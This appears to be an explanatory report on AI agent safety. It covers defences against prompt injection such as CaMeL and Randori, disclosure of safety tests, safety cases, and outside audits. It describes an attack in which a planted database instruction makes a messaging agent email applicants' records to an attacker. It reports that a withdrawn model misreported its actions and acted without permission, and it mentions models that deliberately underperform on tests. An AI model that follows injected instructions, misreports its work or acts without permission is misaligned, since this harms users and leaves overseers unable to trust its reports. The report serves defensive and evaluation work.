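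Garby and colleagues tried to recover some of these tasks with Randori, an agent that can explicitly mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted, which they call endorsement. The agent decides where to use endorsement when it writes its program, before it has read any untrusted data, and the decision is visible in the program. On the banking tasks, Randori's completion rate was about the same as that of CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both successful attacks involved a request to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. Without endorsement, Randori resisted this attack too, but completed fewer tasks.

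They also proved mathematically that their interpreter tracks information correctly. If a program contains no endorsements, even a model that an attacker fully controls can't bypass the policies. The proof doesn't show that a particular endorsement is wise, or which of two payment instructions in the same file is genuine and which is forged.

Agents that use a screen lose more performance with these limits. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, they kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs.

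### When one protected agent instructs another

Developers often have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not make the group safe.

In the paper's example, a user wants to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the applicants' records from a database, a second coordinates the work, and a third sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address. The first two agents treat this text as untrusted, and it doesn't change the programs they write. But the coordinating agent includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats everything in that request as coming from its user. The messaging agent writes a program with an extra step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

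Each agent followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the same weakness exists in any such group of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and users can make a fairly ordinary range of requests. To fix it, they propose sending instructions and data separately. The coordinating agent can write "send the provided content to the recipient" as an instruction and put the summary in a variable that the other agent's privileged model can't read.

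Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacked cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with the remedy. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from 36.1% against GPT-4.1 to zero against GPT-5.5. They caution that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and they cite a large study in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

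By the rule of three, zero successful attacks in 949 cases is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%, even if the cases were independent. GPT-5.5 has the same perfect score with and without CaMeL, so the reason to expect CaMeL to hold against new attacks is the argument about its design, not the score alone.

These tests used no policies, so they show only what fixing the programs in advance can do. Even without policies, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate on a separate set of multi-agent tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The remedy lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

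### Is one layer of enforcement ever enough?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026) that a single layer can't make an agent safe, however well its developers build it. They describe this limit as structural rather than empirical.

One example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. Before it sets off, a first layer can check whether its plan matches the request and respects the residents' rest hours. A second layer checks the robot's surroundings and may detect that one of the rooms is closed for a medical procedure. While the robot is moving, a third layer has to stop it if someone steps into the corridor. Each later check requires information that wasn't available at the stage before, so no single check can replace all three.

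Code outside the model can enforce limits, as it does in CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies by examining only the agent's program before it ran. The other six depended on facts available only during the run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

But the conclusion depends on what counts as a layer. One component could check the plan, the surroundings and the movement in turn. Bensalem and colleagues answer that such a component would contain the three stages internally. That is reasonable, but it means the argument rules out only checking everything at once, and one piece of software could still do all the checks. It is also not obvious that every agent needs all three stages, since an agent that only sends email has no physical movement to control.

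The argument by itself also can't tell us how safe either design would be. Let *U*, *O* and *F* be the events that the first, second and third layers do their jobs. Then

P(safe) ≥ P(*U*) + P(*O*) + P(*F*) − 2

If each of the three layers works 99% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time, even if the layers' failures are related. If each works 80% of the time, that minimum falls to 40%. Bensalem and colleagues accept that these probabilities have to come from records of real runs and that developers must estimate them again when they change the model. If all three layers use the same language model, a single fault may make them all fail at once.

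They cite low scores on safety benchmarks as consistent with their view, but acknowledge that these scores don't prove it. So argument alone can establish that a particular check lacks the information it needs. We need evidence to determine whether the remaining risk is too high for a particular use, and whether more layers would reduce it enough to be worth adding.

### A sound design and a faulty installation

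A proof about a design can't show that developers installed the program correctly. The proof by Garby and colleagues goes further by covering the interpreter that actually runs the agent, but developers still have to label data sources correctly and put the checks in the right places.

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that misconfigured test environments had given agents internet access they were not meant to have. Even a sound plan for an isolated environment could have given no protection in such a case.

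Checking the boundary before each run would catch many mistakes of this kind. A fixed script, running with the same environment and permissions the agent will have, tries to reach an outside website, write outside the project folder and read a protected file. The run starts only if all these attempts fail. The script should also try something the boundary allows, such as contacting an approved server, because otherwise a broken network connection could hide the fact that a barrier is missing.

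For CaMeL, the script could try to send a harmless message to an address taken from a planted email. The policy should stop it, but the message would go out if a developer had accidentally left the policies off. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned them off on purpose for their experiments.

One attempt can be very informative here, unlike in a test of a model, because the same code should produce the same result for the same request. But the script tests the installation rather than the design, and it covers only the routes someone thought to include. A script that tries only ordinary web connections could miss an open route through the system that looks up website names. The settings may also change after the run starts, so the script has to repeat its attempts during long runs.

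## What developers publish about tests of the agents they release

Most users of an agent cannot inspect how its developer installed it or repeat the developer's safety tests, so they depend on what the developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documents for 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It found published results from the developer's own safety tests for only five agents, and documentation of third-party testing for only three.

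### How the index works

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate agents, most of which they found by having language models search the web. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the chat, and handle loosely worded requests. It also had to be a public product that people could use for general tasks without programming, and it needed some evidence of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Claude Code qualified because it can do general work by writing code, but GitHub Copilot did not because it only helps with programming.

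The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in total. Seven of them made the entries, each covering the same kinds of information for every agent, and someone else reviewed every entry. The researchers relied on public documents and ran no tests of their own. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries before publication, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

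Eight of the 45 entries concern safety and evaluation. The table shows how many of these had no public information behind them.

| Type of agent | Agents | Example | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application with tools | 12 | Claude Code | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agent | 5 | Perplexity Comet | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Agent builder for businesses | 13 | HubSpot Breeze | 69 of 104 (66%) |
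| All | 30 | | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight entries. Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study, they count only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The counts may differ because of documents that developers attach to a model's card, as OpenAI did for Codex.

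Claude, ChatGPT and Codex are the three agents with documented third-party testing. The researchers found no information about such testing for 23 others, and the remaining four agents fit neither group. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, so developers were more likely to publish evidence of an agent's capabilities than of its safety.

### What the counts leave out

A developer may test a model without publishing a document about it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems says that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission. The quoted report gives no failure rates or numbers of runs, so outsiders can't examine the tests.

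The index also covers only prominent, general-purpose agents, leaving out specialised ones and those that companies use only internally. It may miss documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. Developers have released many agents since its cutoff date.

Some of the index's limits make developers' disclosure look better than it is. Non-empty entries average 14 words, and an entry may record only that a document exists. The index also counts agents rather than safety claims. A developer might make ten claims about an agent and publish results for one, so the share of claims with evidence that an outsider can examine is probably lower than five in 30.

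### What a useful test report contains

ChatGPT Agent is one of the better-documented products. According to Staufer and colleagues, its system card covers compliance with OpenAI's usage policies, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, false statements, fairness, dangerous weapons knowledge, cyber abilities and autonomy. The card covers the product as well as the model, which matters because the product works in a virtual browser and a terminal with limited network access, and needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout.

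To judge any single result, a reader also needs to know who ran the test, which scaffold they used, which safeguards were on and how many runs they did. Publishing these details is feasible, since METR named the scaffold in which it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI's incident report gives the number of runs and identifies which safeguards were off.

Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent asks before deleting files. In a useful report, the developer might write that an outside company ran version 2.3 of the scaffold 30 times in each of ten scenarios, and that the agent made no unapproved deletions with the approval hook on and four with it off. A reader could then see that the hook matters, and roughly how the model would behave if the hook failed.

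For most agents in the index, developers have published nothing like this. Perplexity's Comet carries out tasks on websites, and users have little chance to step in once it starts. Security researchers found several ways to inject instructions into it in 2025. Perplexity has published research on preventing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. HubSpot had outsiders try to break into its Breeze agent but published neither their methods nor their results.

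Breeze also shows why the gap is hard to close. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the scaffold, and a business customer chooses the tools and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot can't foresee every customer's set-up, and the customer can't inspect the model. OpenAI's tests of the model aren't enough, because each configuration needs its own test.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. The developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim.

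For the invented coding agent, the broad claim might be that it will not delete a user's files without approval. The developer could support this with three narrower claims:

1. Every deletion passes through the approval hook. The evidence is a review of the code and a series of attempts to delete a planted file.
2. The agent cannot reach files outside the project folder. The evidence is a script that tries to do so from inside the sandbox.
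3. If the hook fails, the model still usually asks. The evidence is the 300 runs with the hook off.

A reviewer might notice that the hook recognises the command line's delete command but not a Python program that deletes the same file. The first claim would then be false, no matter how many times the planted file survived. The user's protection inside the project folder would depend on the third claim, which failed in four of 300 runs. Readers would not learn this from a system card that reported only "no unapproved deletions".

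Early work on safety cases for AI mostly concerned catastrophes. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described four kinds of argument, including that a system can't cause a catastrophe and that strong enough controls would prevent one. The first kind becomes harder to make as models improve. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it has dangerous abilities or that it deliberately does badly on tests of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, but it excludes companies that build products on someone else's model, so it wouldn't cover the products that Perplexity and HubSpot build that way.

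In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation could fall short of a full safety case, which OpenAI describes as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that the company already prepares explicit safety cases before certain training runs, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. These presumably fall short of the full safety cases OpenAI aspires to.

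OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They call for tracking whether models recognise tests and storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them later. The research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would approve each run. thezvi would add the board and technical staff to the approvers, and objects that the guidelines don't treat an attempted violation as an incident if something prevented it. This omission is important for agents because a count of successful escapes would be zero even if a sandbox had blocked nine attempts to reach the internet.

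In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to deployment. The company now requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each stage, from research to internal use to public release. The post also covers Codex as it runs on a user's computer. Of the late-2026 developments, this one comes closest to the agent that people use. But the reviewers OpenAI names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so outsiders can examine only what the company publishes.

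Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also propose that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on 1 December, OpenAI wants to base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Third parties cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity is also a property of the model alone, so it would not change if a developer gave the agent a new tool or removed an approval step.

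### Auditors from outside

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Its 2026 law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and the strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). From January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, such a developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Laws in California and New York are otherwise very similar but require no audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026).

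The auditor will check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls for compliance are adequate, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law requires the developer to follow its own published safety framework. If the developer promises there to test an agent in its scaffold, the auditor can ask whether it did. If it promises only to test the model, it could apparently pass the audit without testing the agent. The law also requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, but a change to the scaffold alone doesn't seem to require one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU rules, also uses the model as its unit of assessment.

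In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agrees to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The accord's text, published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), covers both training and deployment and includes controls to keep models from hacking into systems. Those controls bear more directly on what agents do than anything in the Illinois audit. However, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the accord sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two auditors could therefore reach the same verdict after very different tests, and the public might not see the verdict or the tests.

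On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

Developers say that safety checks are expensive. Altman considers the significant costs worth paying, and OpenAI admits its new reviews slow its releases. The greater worry is competition, since a company that holds back a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI says it paused training even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI wants common rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called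 on its behalf for mandatory national requirements, and thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

The cost of testing may justify running fewer tests, but it is a poor reason to withhold the results of tests already run. A developer that has tested its agent can report the scaffold's version and the number of runs at almost no extra cost.

A better reason for withholding test results is that a detailed account of an agent's weaknesses could help an attacker. Staufer and colleagues considered this risk and limited their index to information that was already public. But a developer can withhold the text of a successful attack and still publish how often attacks succeeded, and an auditor can examine the rest in confidence. Secrecy also has drawbacks. The US government reviews frontier models under a confidential framework, and ARI's *Coalition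 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urges it to publish the framework. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, fears that classified testing could turn into a licensing system, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

Developers also release new versions quickly. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI had a candidate for its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, so an annual audit could describe agents that nobody uses any more. A long review before each release would cause delays instead. An early draft of the order behind the federal review allowed 90 days, but after industry objections the signed version cut this to 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In June, OpenAI proposed that government evaluators test the most capable models and recommend changes, without the power to block a release.

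Evaluators without that power need to publish their findings, because they depend on customers and legislators to act on them. Fast releases are also a reason to automate tests and rerun them on every version. An auditor could then check once a year that the developer had done so, and users could look up the results for their version.
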